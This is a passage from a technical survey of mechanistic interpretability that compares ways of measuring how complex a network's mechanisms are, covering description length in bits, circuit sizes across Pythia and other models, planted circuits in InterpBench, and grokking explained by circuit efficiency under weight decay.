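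| One large matrix | 3 | 256 | 2,096 | 2,288 |
| Animal and colour parts that share a signal | 10 | 208 | 1,824 | 2,464 |
| Separate animal and colour parts | 9 | 200 | 1,744 | 2,320 |

The single matrix is the simplest decomposition by number of parts but the most complex in bits, because its one box contains all 256 parameters. Measuring in bits therefore corrects a serious fault of component counts, which treat a whole MLP block and a single neuron as equals. But the correction depends on the constants used to calculate the bits. Gauderis and colleagues write that their constants matter less than the direction of the inequality, yet above about 75 bits per box or wire the direction changes and the single matrix again becomes the simplest.

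They have no general measure of the interpreter's effort, which varies from person to person. They suggest choosing a code that gives short descriptions to structures people are likely to find easy, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. Compression then improves the whole explanation, provided the code tracks ease of understanding. This is a sensible way to look for readable explanations, but structural cost is the relevant measure of what training favours, because gradient descent has no reason to prefer what people find easy.

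### The code and its precision

The choice of code can also reverse the result of the two-dictionary example. With 10 bits per value instead of 8, dictionary one takes 1,200 bits and dictionary two takes 1,199, including the extra residual bits, so dictionary two again has the shorter description, by one bit. With the more efficient index code, log₂(N choose k), naming the features takes 486 bits for dictionary one and 339 for dictionary two. Dictionary one then still has the shorter description at 10 bits per value, and loses that advantage only above 15.

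Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, recall a standard theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, however large the object is. The constant hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it could easily exceed the 59 bits that separate the two dictionaries. The theorem concerns the shortest possible program, which no general algorithm can find, so any description length that an analyst reports is an upper bound on the shortest length, like the size of a circuit found by search.

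Choosing the precision is a bigger problem than choosing the language. The table of the two dictionaries gives only the extra bits needed for the larger residual, because the full number depends on the step Δ. If Δ is one-sixteenth of the residual's standard deviation under dictionary one, the residual takes about 12,400 bits, and the totals are about 13,480 and 13,540. Halving Δ adds 2,048 bits to both totals, which leaves their difference unchanged but moves their ratio closer to 1. We can therefore use bits to rank two explanations, but not to claim that one mechanism is twice as complex as another, unless there is a reason for a particular Δ.

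The values and weights in an explanation don't all need the same precision either. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that rounding a subcomponent's weights causes some error every time the network uses it. If the error grows with the square of the imprecision, a subcomponent used 1,000 times as often as another needs about 5 more bits per number to keep its total error equally small. Counting subcomponents doesn't capture this difference, and neither does assigning a flat 8 bits to every number.

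### What the error bits measure

A Gaussian code uses bits to encode every difference between the true activations and the reconstruction, whether or not the difference affects the network's output. Random noise in a direction that later layers ignore can add as many bits as a missing feature that changes the answer. Much of the error could also have a simple source. Engels and colleagues could predict part of the SAE error from the activations, so a code that used this would be shorter. How much shorter depends partly on the available computing power. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a pseudorandom generator, whose output comes from a short program but looks like noise to any observer with limited computing time. A residual that takes many bits to encode is therefore evidence of missing information, but not necessarily of a complicated missing mechanism.

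The obvious remedy is to measure errors in bits by their effect on the output. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran their language model using only the subcomponents marked as needed, its prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. That increase is a third of a bit per token. By comparison, naming 205 subcomponents out of 9,972 takes about 1,440 bits, even with the more efficient code.

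Adding these two numbers for each token doesn't make sense. The model's vocabulary has 50,277 entries, so stating the next token with no explanation takes under 16 bits, and minimising the total would mean giving no explanation. An explanation can reduce the total only if it covers many outputs at once, as ARC's 23 bits cover 256 outputs. This is a good reason for the usual practice of holding the error below a limit and minimising the rest, which Ayonrinde and colleagues and Gauderis and colleagues follow. But this practice requires choosing an error tolerance, which a single total in bits was supposed to make unnecessary.

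### Dividing the cost of a shared dictionary

In the two-dictionary example, each entry is a direction with 2,048 numbers. At 8 bits per number, dictionary two takes about 17 billion bits and dictionary one about 270 million. Even if the two left equal errors, so that dictionary two saved 540 bits per token, it would need about 31 million tokens to make up the difference. The dictionary adds little to the description of a whole training set, but it is nearly the entire description when the data is a few hundred prompts that test one behaviour.

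Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the dictionary as a constant that becomes negligible for large datasets. Bushnaq and colleagues do the same in one part of the score they use to group subcomponents, but they also consider a reader who wants to understand a single input without a dictionary and so needs the weights themselves. Each subcomponent in their model has between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers. At 8 bits per number, 205 subcomponents take 2.5 to 6.3 million bits, compared with 1,440 bits for a reader who already has the dictionary. A setting, again called α, determines how much each reader counts.

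Comparing behaviours also raises the question of how to assign the bits in shared parts. Suppose behaviour X needs 100 bits of its own machinery and a 900-bit part that eight other behaviours also use, while behaviour Y needs 500 bits that nothing else uses.

| How to charge for the shared part | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| In full to every behaviour that uses it | 1,000 | 500 |
| Equally among the nine behaviours | 200 | 500 |
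| Not at all, because the network has it anyway | 100 | 500 |

X is the more complex behaviour under the first rule and the simpler one under the other two. Each rule suits a different question. Counting the shared part in full is right for a network that learns X from scratch and nothing else. If the network has already learned the shared part for other reasons, training has to find only the remaining 100 bits, so the last rule is better for predicting what the network learns next. Under that rule, a behaviour's complexity depends on what else the network can do and the order in which it learned its behaviours. This is likely the normal case, since models often reuse components across tasks.

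Measuring in bits solves some of the problems with counting. It removes the reward for leaving computation in error nodes, and it lets a large unit add more bits than a small one. But the analyst still has to choose a code instead of units, choose a precision or keep the original tolerance, and decide how to allocate the bits needed to describe the dictionary. If the analyst finds a circuit by ablation, its length in bits also depends on the ablation value and the corrupted inputs. Weight decomposition scales down parts of the weights, so it needs no replacement activation, but the analyst then has to decide how strong an adversary those parts must withstand.

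## Subgraph size compared across models and inputs

If subgraph size measures how complex a behaviour is, roughly the same behaviours should need large subgraphs in different models, and difficult inputs should need more parts than easy ones. Most of the circuits so far came from one model and a set of prompts written for one task, so they test neither prediction well. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the subgraph needed to reproduce a model's next-token prediction on ordinary text. They used ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and about 5,000 passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

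### Tracing a subgraph for any sentence

Each node in the graph is the state of one token at one point in the network, and each edge is an operation that contributes to that state. For example, an attention head moving information from "keys" to "cabinet" is one edge. In each layer, every token also has one edge for the MLP block and two for the residual connections that carry its state forward. For a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, the graph for a 100-token input has 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges.

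Each edge e delivers a vector vₑ to a node. Its score is the sum of the vector's absolute values, divided by the same sum for all the edges entering that node:

score(e) = ‖vₑ‖₁ / Σ ‖vₑ′‖₁

If three edges deliver vectors of size 6, 3 and 1, their scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The search starts from the last token's final state and adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into it, along with the node at the other end of that edge. It then keeps adding the highest-scoring remaining edge that leads into any node in the subgraph, until it reaches a chosen number of edges. Scores don't shrink with distance from the output, whereas the influence scores in attribution graphs multiply along each path. An edge with a score of 0.6 that reaches the output only through a weak connection can therefore enter before an edge with a score of 0.3 that feeds the output directly.

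To test the subgraph, which they call a trace, Kervadec and colleagues set every other edge to zero and compare the resulting probabilities P̂ with the full model's probabilities P, using the total variation distance:

error = ½ Σ |P(v) − P̂(v)|

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the full model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the trace gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The error is ½ (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.2, which is the amount of probability that would have to move between tokens for the trace to match the full model.

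This method needs no corrupted inputs, so it can treat all passages alike. But it relies on the size of activations, and a large vector can point in a direction that later layers ignore while a small one changes the answer. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that their scores carry no causal guarantee, but two checks suggest that the traces find edges that matter. At every size, the traces had lower error than random ones that gave priority to residual and MLP edges. Deleting a trace's attention and MLP edges from the full model also did severe damage once the trace held more than about 0.01 percent of the graph. Zero-ablation is a further concern, since it made IOI circuits much larger than other kinds of ablation did, and the sizes are upper bounds in any case.

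### How much of the graph a prediction needs

A trace with about 0.1 percent of the edges, or about 5,022 edges on the 100-token example, is enough to recover the model's most likely next token. With about 1 percent, or 50,221 edges, the trace recovers 40 to 60 percent of the probability mass. Going beyond 60 percent takes roughly ten times as many edges. The size of the trace for one passage can therefore vary a hundredfold, depending on how much of the prediction it has to reproduce.

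The figure of 0.1 percent also makes the trace sound smaller than it is, because attention accounts for over 99 percent of the possible edges. Every head can connect every token to every earlier one. In a trace of this size, only about half of the edges are attention edges, while 20 percent are MLP edges and 30 percent are residual connections. At those proportions, the trace in the 100-token example would contain about 1,000 MLP edges, a third of all the MLP edges in the graph, but only one in 2,000 of the attention edges. Each MLP edge represents a whole block processing one token.

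Shares are also hard to compare between inputs. The number of attention edges grows with the square of the input's length, so the same model has only about 1.27 million edges on a 50-token input. If the subgraph for a 50-token passage contains 0.2 percent of the edges and the subgraph for a 100-token passage contains 0.1 percent, the shorter passage's subgraph has twice the share but about half as many edges.

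### Do models agree about which inputs need more?

Kervadec and colleagues computed a single number for each input by measuring the error at 26 trace sizes and taking the area under the curve of error against size. They call this number the computation density. It is low if a small trace reproduces the prediction, and high if the error persists until the trace includes most of the graph.

The scale of the size axis can change which of two inputs counts as denser. They describe the area as using the logarithm of the size, but their formula uses the size itself. In an invented example, input P has an error of 1 until the trace reaches 1 percent of the graph and 0.02 after that. Input Q has an error of 1 until the trace reaches 0.01 percent and 0.1 after that. On the plain scale, Q is more than three times as dense as P (0.100 against 0.030), because nearly all of the axis lies above 1 percent.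 On a logarithmic scale starting at 0.001 percent, P is about twice as dense as Q (3.04 against 1.40).

The table shows the rank correlations they found. The last column converts each correlation into the probability that two randomly chosen inputs would rank in the same order on both measures, assuming roughly normal distributions. Unrelated measures would give 50 percent.

| Density compared with | Rank correlation | Pairs in the expected order |
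|---|---|---|
| Density in another model | 0.26 to 0.71, mean 0.52 | 59 to 76%, 68% at the mean |
| Entropy of the model's prediction | 0.04 to 0.37, mean 0.22 | 51 to 63%, 57% at the mean |
| Frequency of the likeliest next token | −0.45 to −0.22 | 57 to 65% (rarer is denser) |

All of these correlations are statistically significant, but with thousands of inputs even a correlation of 0.04 is significant. The agreement between models is the most useful result for a measure of complexity, because it suggests that density partly reflects the input and not just the network. However, a typical pair of models would disagree a third of the time about which of two passages is denser.

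The correlation with entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty, is too weak to predict much about a single input. It may also be partly due to how error is measured. When the model gives one token a probability of 0.99, a trace that gets this token right has almost no error left. When the model spreads its probability over hundreds of tokens, the trace has to reproduce all of those probabilities, even if the model computed them in a simple way.

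Uncertainty isn't the same as complexity. Naming the capital of the state containing Dallas takes two steps of recall, but a model can be confident of the answer. After "My favourite number is", a model should be uncertain, though there is little to work out. The rarity of the next word is a slightly better indicator of complexity, because a model can often predict "the" from general word frequencies, while a rare name usually depends on details of the context. Kervadec and colleagues propose density as a possible measure of linguistic complexity on these grounds. But if small traces default to common words, they will be right more often when the answer is common, regardless of how the full model found it.

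Neither entropy nor token rarity explains most of the agreement between models. If two models were uncertain about exactly the same passages, a correlation of 0.22 with entropy in each would produce a correlation of only about 0.05 between their densities. Shared rarity would produce a correlation between 0.05 and 0.20. The observed mean is 0.52. Some of the remaining agreement could reflect real differences in how much computation the passages require, and some could come from passage length, which is nearly the same for every model and affects graph size. A better test would compare passages of equal length, entropy and token frequency that differ in the number of reasoning steps.

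### A share that falls while the count rises

Comparing circuits across models of different sizes requires choosing between counts and shares. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* illustrates this with five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the main task, the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to copy the target as its next word. The four larger models get at least 92.9 percent of these right, and Pythia-70m gets between 30 and 67 percent, depending on how common the words are.

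The study used ACDC and reports the average share of edges kept. The copying counts below are these shares multiplied by the number of possible edges. The last column gives sizes for a second task, subject–verb agreement.

| Model | Possible edges | Share kept, copying | Edges kept, copying | Edges kept, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 1,324 | 30.9% | 409 | 30 |
| Pythia-160m | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 99 |
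| Pythia-410m | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,546 | 133 |
| Pythia-1b | 10,009 | 9.1% | 911 | 151 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,256 | 386 |

The copying circuit's share of the model's edges fell by a factor of 11 from the smallest model to the largest, but its number of edges rose by a factor of 5.5. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes the circuits as becoming sparser with scale, which is true of their share of edges. Explaining every edge would take much more work for the largest model's circuit than for the smallest's.

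The count measures a mechanism better than the share does, because adding a thousand idle heads to a network would lower the share without changing how the network copies a word. The share is more useful for judging how much of a model one could prune for a task. The count leaves out the bits needed to identify the circuit's edges. With the efficient code from the previous section, the copying circuit takes about 1,200 bits in Pythia-70m and 14,800 in Pythia-1.4b, a 13-fold increase.

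Neither measure follows the number of parameters. Pythia-1b has fewer layers and heads than Pythia-410m, so it has an eighth as many possible edges. Compared with the circuits in Pythia-410m, its copying circuit is about a quarter of the size, but its agreement circuit is slightly larger.

Some of these differences come from the search. The study used a separate ACDC threshold for each model, and the circuits used to set the thresholds had about twice the error in the two largest models as in the smallest (a KL divergence of 0.48 and 0.50, against 0.24). Another search method, EAP-IG, needed 1.5 times as many edges as ACDC in Pythia-70m and 5 times as many in Pythia-1.4b to recover even half of the model's accuracy. With EAP-IG, the copying circuit was about 18 times as large in Pythia-1.4b as in Pythia-70m, compared with 5.5 times as large with ACDC.

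Larger models also had larger circuits in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026). On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, circuits grew from 4,521 edges in GPT-2 Large to 9,123 in Llama-7B. The share of the behaviour they preserved fell from 86 to 81 percent, so the size gap would probably be wider if both circuits preserved the same share. Circuit size doesn't always grow with capability, since weight-sparse models have far smaller circuits than dense models of equal loss.

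The tolerance can determine which of two models has the smaller circuit, even when the task and search method are the same. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares a standard model with an adversarially trained one on the IOI task. The standard model needs fewer edges to reach 70 percent faithfulness, and the two tie at 85 percent. At 90 percent the standard model needs 4,000 edges and the adversarially trained model needs 1,000. At 95 percent they need 16,000 and 2,000. The order reverses as it did for the invented mechanisms A and B. The area under the faithfulness curve is still better for the standard model, although its circuit is eight times as large at 95 percent.

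### Different circuits for one computation

Two models could have circuits of different sizes because they use different algorithms, or because they implement the same algorithm differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides evidence that circuits can differ greatly even when the computation is the same. The study drew words for the copying task from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a natural mixture, and ran each search three times in each model, which gave 75 circuits. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits shared on average 37 percent of their combined edges when they came from different bands and 39 percent when they came from the same band.

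Edges found for only one word-frequency band improved accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own, which suggests that the edges found only for rare words don't do anything special for rare words. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. When the researchers replaced a model's internal state at the last token with its state from a prompt in another band, these four models gave the other prompt's answer at least 94 percent of the time.

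The method can detect different computations when they exist. To test this, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule was to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came after it. The other was to ignore the rest of the context and look up the answer in a memorised table. In these models, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

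Tigges and colleagues (2024) had already found similar stability across training and model size. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they tracked circuits for IOI and for predicting the next item in a series through 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training, and in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The algorithms stayed the same even though the individual components changed.

For copying, the shared edges in the four larger Pythia models tend to involve the same two kinds of attention head. One kind attends to the previous token, and the other uses that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If these models use the same algorithm, the nearly fourfold range in their circuit sizes, from 911 to 3,546 edges, reflects differences in how each network implements it and how the search pruned it, so a count from one model is a poor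 guide to the algorithm's complexity.

Within a model, circuit size can be more stable than the specific edges in the circuit. On the agreement task, 28 to 367 edges, depending on the model, appeared in at least three of five circuits. This is close to the size of single circuits, which had 30 to 386 edges. The shared sets were about as accurate as the single circuits.

This stability can disappear depending on how researchers test a circuit. Many studies select edges but test the circuit with every outgoing connection of the selected components left active. In Pythia-1.4b, the copying edges common to all five conditions reached about 12 percent accuracy by themselves, and about 97 percent when their components kept all their other connections. A study that counts only the selected edges but leaves the other connections active during testing will report a circuit far smaller than the one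 that performed the task.

### Does size rise with difficulty?

Ranking tasks by circuit size gives the same order in several models, which is encouraging. In all five Pythia models, the copying circuit is 6 to 27 times as large as the agreement circuit. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* tested three models on both WinoGrande and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a short description. In all three, the HellaSwag circuits had about twice as many edges as the WinoGrande circuits. The HellaSwag circuits also preserved less of the behaviour, so comparing circuits with equal error would probably widen the gap.

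These orders may not reflect difficulty. Copying is easy for the four larger Pythia models, but it may need more edges than agreement because the circuit has to pick one word from the whole vocabulary instead of choosing between "is" and "are". The effect of rare words also differs between tasks. In Pythia-1.4b, copying circuits had about 2,600 edges for the rarest words and 2,000 for the most common, which fits the density result. But agreement circuits showed no consistent trend, and in Pythia-160m they grew from 92 edges for rare nouns to 109 for common ones.

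Kisako and colleagues provide a better controlled comparison. They gave five models the same three-term expressions, such as 2 × 12 + 3, and instructed them either to calculate the answer or to spell out the expression in words. The corrupted expressions were also the same for both tasks. With 2.5 percent of the edges, the calculation circuits had a faithfulness of 0.41 to 0.61, while the spelling circuits reached 0.92 to 0.98. Calculating therefore seems to need more edges than spelling in every model. The gap is partly due to the test scoring only the first token of the answer, which meant a spelling circuit could succeed by turning "2" into "two" without using the rest of the expression.

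A stricter test would hold the operation fixed and add operands. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares sums such as 10 + 50 with sums such as 10 + 30 + 20 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again using circuits of a fixed size, here 5 percent of the edges. Faithfulness was 0.93 for two operands and 0.90 for three. The two-operand circuit did as well on three-operand sums as the three-operand circuit did, although the two shared only 36 percent of their edges. These results give little sign that an extra operand needs a larger mechanism, but 5 percent of this model's edges is roughly 50,000, which may be more than either sum requires. Neither study reports the smallest circuit at a fixed error for each number of operands.

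Adding a third name to the IOI task has no consistent effect. The table shows the faithfulness of each model's circuit on its own version of the task, at 5 percent of the edges.

| Model | Two names | Three names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.98 |

In Llama, though, the circuit found with three names scored 0.98 on two-name sentences, while the two-name circuit scored only 0.57 on three-name sentences. The harder version seems to require everything the easier one does and more, which a fixed circuit size can't show. The same study asked models which object was in a given box and varied the number of boxes from two to eight. Faithfulness didn't fall steadily as the number of boxes increased in either model tested.

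The small transformers with two rules offer the cleanest comparison of counts, because both rules run in one network on prompts that differ by a single token. In all six models that passed the check for separate mechanisms, the circuit for copying from the context had more edges (73 to 91) than the circuit for the memorised table (29 to 47). Description length could easily give the opposite order. The copying rule is short and works for any token, while a table of arbitrary pairs needs bits for every entry. A table that rearranged 64 tokens at random would take about 296 bits to state. Ablations showed that the models relied on their MLP blocks for the table, and each block counts as one node however many pairs its weights store.

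## Small networks whose mechanisms are known

The researchers who trained small transformers on two rules knew in advance which computations to look for. Researchers know in more detail how some other small networks work, because they built the mechanisms in or worked them out completely. With these networks, they can test directly whether a search recovers a mechanism's true size and whether size predicts which mechanism a network learns.

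### Planting a circuit

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. The program specifies every step, so researchers know which heads and MLP blocks carry it out. Miller and colleagues, for example, tested ablation methods on a compiled program that computes the share of characters so far that are "x". But compiled transformers look little like trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition.

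Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 more realistic transformers to contain a given circuit, usually one from a compiled program. Suppose a head in the compiled transformer computes the share of x's, and a head in the new transformer is assigned the same job. The researchers run both networks on "axbx" but replace the two heads' activations with those from "bbbb". Training rewards the new network for matching the compiled one's output, so its head learns to carry the share. The researchers also swap the activations of components that have no assigned job, and training penalises any resulting change in the output.

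Training a transformer to reproduce a known program can fail. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to add 30 programs to the benchmark. For 21 of them, the trained transformer did not reproduce the program on new inputs, and another program did not compile in time. Only eight were usable, so planted circuits may overrepresent mechanisms that are easy to train.

### Do searches return the right number of edges?

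Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two compiled transformers. It performed poorly when they replaced activations with values from corrupted inputs, but it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold when they used zeros instead. Bhaskar and colleagues also recovered both circuits perfectly using Edge Pruning. A search can therefore find a circuit's true size, at least in a very clean network and with suitable settings.

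The InterpBench transformers are harder. Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on 16 of them and found that ACDC and EAP-IG were best at ranking planted edges above the rest. Yin and colleagues counted the missed and superfluous edges on the same 16 tasks. Missed edges made up 72 to 81 percent of the errors for each of the three methods in their main comparison. The table shows averages calculated from their results for EAP-IG.

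| Planted edges | Number of tasks | Edges found | Correct edges found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 2 | 6.5 | 4 |

The counts are too low, but they put the tasks in the right order, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to rank mechanisms by size. However, the number of edges found depends on where the analyst cuts off the ranking of edges, and a cut-off tuned on circuits of known size could produce this order by itself. The count can also be nearly right when the circuit is wrong. For extracting the unique tokens from a string, EAP-IG returned seven edges instead of eight, and five of the seven were wrong. For classifying a series of numbers as rising, falling or constant, it returned two edges instead of three, and both were wrong.

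Even a perfect count would be a poor measure of how complex these tasks are. The nine tasks with two planted edges include returning the input unchanged, checking whether a word's length is odd or even, and reversing every word except those on a list. A chain of two edges has only one component between input and output, so that component has to implement the whole function.

The true size also depends on which connections count as edges. For ten other InterpBench tasks, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, kept every outgoing connection of each planted component, because leaving some out could change what the circuit computes. Their planted circuits have 72 to 587 edges, compared with 2 to 8 in Yin and colleagues' work. Their choice of the largest circuits that passed their checks may explain some of this gap, but most of it probably comes from the different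 definition of an edge.

The planted circuit may not be the whole mechanism, either. Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average activations. Accuracy on the 14 classification tasks then ranged from 63 percent, for returning the input unchanged, to 100 percent. Training had swapped the unassigned components one at a time, so it did little to make the network robust to changes in all of them at once. On most of these tasks, a search that required 95 percent accuracy under this ablation would have to return more than the planted circuit, and the benchmark would count the extra edges as mistakes.

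Geng and colleagues found that the faithfulness score can also be higher for a wrong circuit of the right size. They replaced some parts of each planted circuit with others, then compared how well the planted and altered circuits reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. On a task that swaps neighbouring numbers, the worse circuit of the pair had the higher faithfulness score under zero-ablation in 72 percent of comparisons. In those cases, it matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the better circuit, on average. When the ablation used activations from other prompts instead of zeros, the error rate was 1 percent on this task and at most 9 percent on the other nine. A search that minimises size at a fixed level of faithfulness could therefore report the size of a circuit that the network doesn't use, especially under zero-ablation.

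Networks that learn a known algorithm in training may also use more units than the standard construction. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examined transformers trained to find an earlier occurrence of a token, copy the token that followed it, and then repeat the step with the copied token. The standard construction for this task has four units. In one transformer, a search kept those four and three more, and removing the extra three cut the circuit's accuracy from 92 to 59 percent. This network's mechanism is therefore better counted as seven units, although four are enough to describe the algorithm.

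### Grokking on modular addition

To test whether size predicts which solution training selects, researchers need a task with at least two known solutions. Tasks that produce grokking have two, since the network first memorises the training data, then switches to the general rule long after its training accuracy is nearly perfect.

The standard example is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number p. With p = 113, the answer to 100 + 20 is 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the rule that small transformers learn. The network places each number on a circle, as on a clock face, and turns addition into rotation. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The network combines two numbers using identities such as

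cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and gives each possible answer c a logit roughly proportional to the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over its frequencies. Every cosine in this sum equals 1 when c is the right answer.

There are 56 different frequencies for p = 113, but the transformers use only three to eight, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). In principle one is enough, but then the right answer scores only 0.0015 higher than the next best, because cos(2π/113) is 0.9985. With frequencies 1 and 14 together, the gap is 0.099, about 64 times as large. Extra frequencies therefore let the network give the right answer a higher probability with weights of the same size, so the number of frequencies depends on more than the rule the network learns.

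The number of frequencies also depends on the architecture. According to the same 2025 paper, one-layer MLPs use about p/2 frequencies, here all 56, and different training settings can produce different circuits. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time, also rely on a few frequencies. The frequency count for one arithmetic rule thus ranges from 3 to 56.

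The count is more informative within a single training run. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) introduced Fourier frequency density, which is low when a few frequencies dominate and falls as a network groks modular addition. But a different measure tracks progress better for modular multiplication.

Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorisation, formation of the general circuit, and cleanup, in which the network removes its memorising components. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) places the jump in test performance in the cleanup phase. The general circuit already exists by then, but the memorised answers interfere with it. Training therefore strengthens one mechanism while another is still running, rather than choosing between them.

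### Grokking on sparse parity

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found the clearest case of a small circuit replacing a large one. In sparse parity, the network must determine whether a few particular positions in a string of bits contain an odd number of ones, without being told which positions matter. At first, a dense subnetwork of many neurons dominates its predictions and generalises poorly. Then the weights of a few neurons grow rapidly while those of the others slowly shrink, and the few neurons come to dominate its predictions.

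In both tasks, the final solution is sparse by at least one measure, as a count of parts would predict. But the networks learned the memorising solution first, so the count doesn't predict which mechanism a network learns earlier. It is also unclear whether the networks end up with the sparse solution because it has fewer parts or because of another property that usually accompanies having fewer parts.

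### Why memorising costs more as data grows

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that the deciding factor is the size of the weights. Their networks minimise

loss = prediction loss + α × ½‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖ is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The second term is called weight decay, and α sets its strength. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still reduce the prediction loss by making its logits larger, which makes it more confident. Larger logits usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces a given logit with a small parameter norm, so training can lower the total loss by moving weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one.

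If a network has learned the general rule, it needs no change when the training set gains an example, because it already gets that example right. A network that memorises has to store the new example, which takes more weight if its existing answers are to stay as confident. The weight needed to memorise therefore grows with the number of examples, while the weight needed for the rule stays the same.

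Suppose, for illustration, that memorising takes 2 units of squared norm per example and the general rule takes 600 units however many examples there are. Memorising is more efficient with 100 examples, when it takes 200 units, but less efficient with 1,000, when it takes 2,000. The two are equally efficient at 300 examples, and Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size. Stronger weight decay multiplies the penalty on both by the same factor, so it shouldn't move this point.

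Varma and colleagues tested the theory mainly on addition modulo 113. They trained networks on random labels so that they could only memorise, and found that the norm needed for a given logit rose with dataset size. It didn't change with dataset size in networks that had learned the rule.

The theory also predicts that generalisation is reversible. When Varma and colleagues took a network that had grokked and continued training it on a small enough subset of the data, its test accuracy fell to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. The drop was sharp and came at almost the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay. Near that size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient and might both affect the output. Of 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums, at least six showed a delayed improvement in test accuracy that ended at a clearly middling level.

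Ungrokking is strong evidence that the preferred mechanism depends on the data as well as on the mechanism itself. A component count might predict the same reversal, since memorising fewer examples could take fewer components. Varma and colleagues did not count components, so their results don't rule this out. The prediction depends on which components are counted, though. If the memorised answers sit in the weights of one MLP block, storing more of them adds no heads, blocks or edges, so a count of those would predict no critical dataset size. In the small transformers with two rules, the memorised table had the smaller circuit when measured in edges.

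The efficiency theory is incomplete. Networks can grok without weight decay, though more slowly, and Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits in some other way. Efficiency also varied considerably between training runs, perhaps because the runs settled on different key frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the frequencies in two-layer networks to a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which parts that happen to start with an advantage come to dominate. If so, chance at the start of training partly determines which circuit the network learns.

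A long delay before generalising is not a sign that the general rule is complex. In a simulation, Varma and colleagues got grokking only when the general circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports that multiplying the initial weights by a constant can turn this delay on or off with the same data, architecture and regularisation.

### Fewer parts or smaller weights?

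A simple calculation shows when parameter norm and the number of parts agree. Suppose a mechanism consists of n identical copies working in parallel, each a chain of κ weights of size a. Each copy adds a^κ to the logit, so producing a logit of L requires naᵏ = L with k = κ. The total squared norm is

n × κ × a² = κ × L^(2/κ) × n^(1 − 2/κ)

Here are the results for L = 8:

| Weights in each chain | Squared norm, 1 copy | Squared norm, 8 copies |
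|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 24 |

With one weight per chain, the weight decay penalty is lower for many small parts than for one large one. With two weights the penalty is the same, and with three or more it is lower for a single part. Circuit size would therefore predict the effect of weight decay only for chains of at least three weights. In Varma and colleagues' simulation, the number of modeled layers similarly determines whether the best solution drops the less efficient circuit completely or keeps a weaker version of it.

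In real transformers, attention and normalisation break the simple relation between weights and logits. But the calculation shows that a preference for small weights does not necessarily favour few parts.

### From pinned parameters to probability

Another possible reason for training to favour small mechanisms is that more weight settings implement them. Suppose that a mechanism works only if k parameters each stay within a window covering a fraction e of their possible range, while all the others can take any value. If the windows are independent, the share of parameter space where the mechanism works is

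share = eᵏ, so −log(share) = k × log(1/e)

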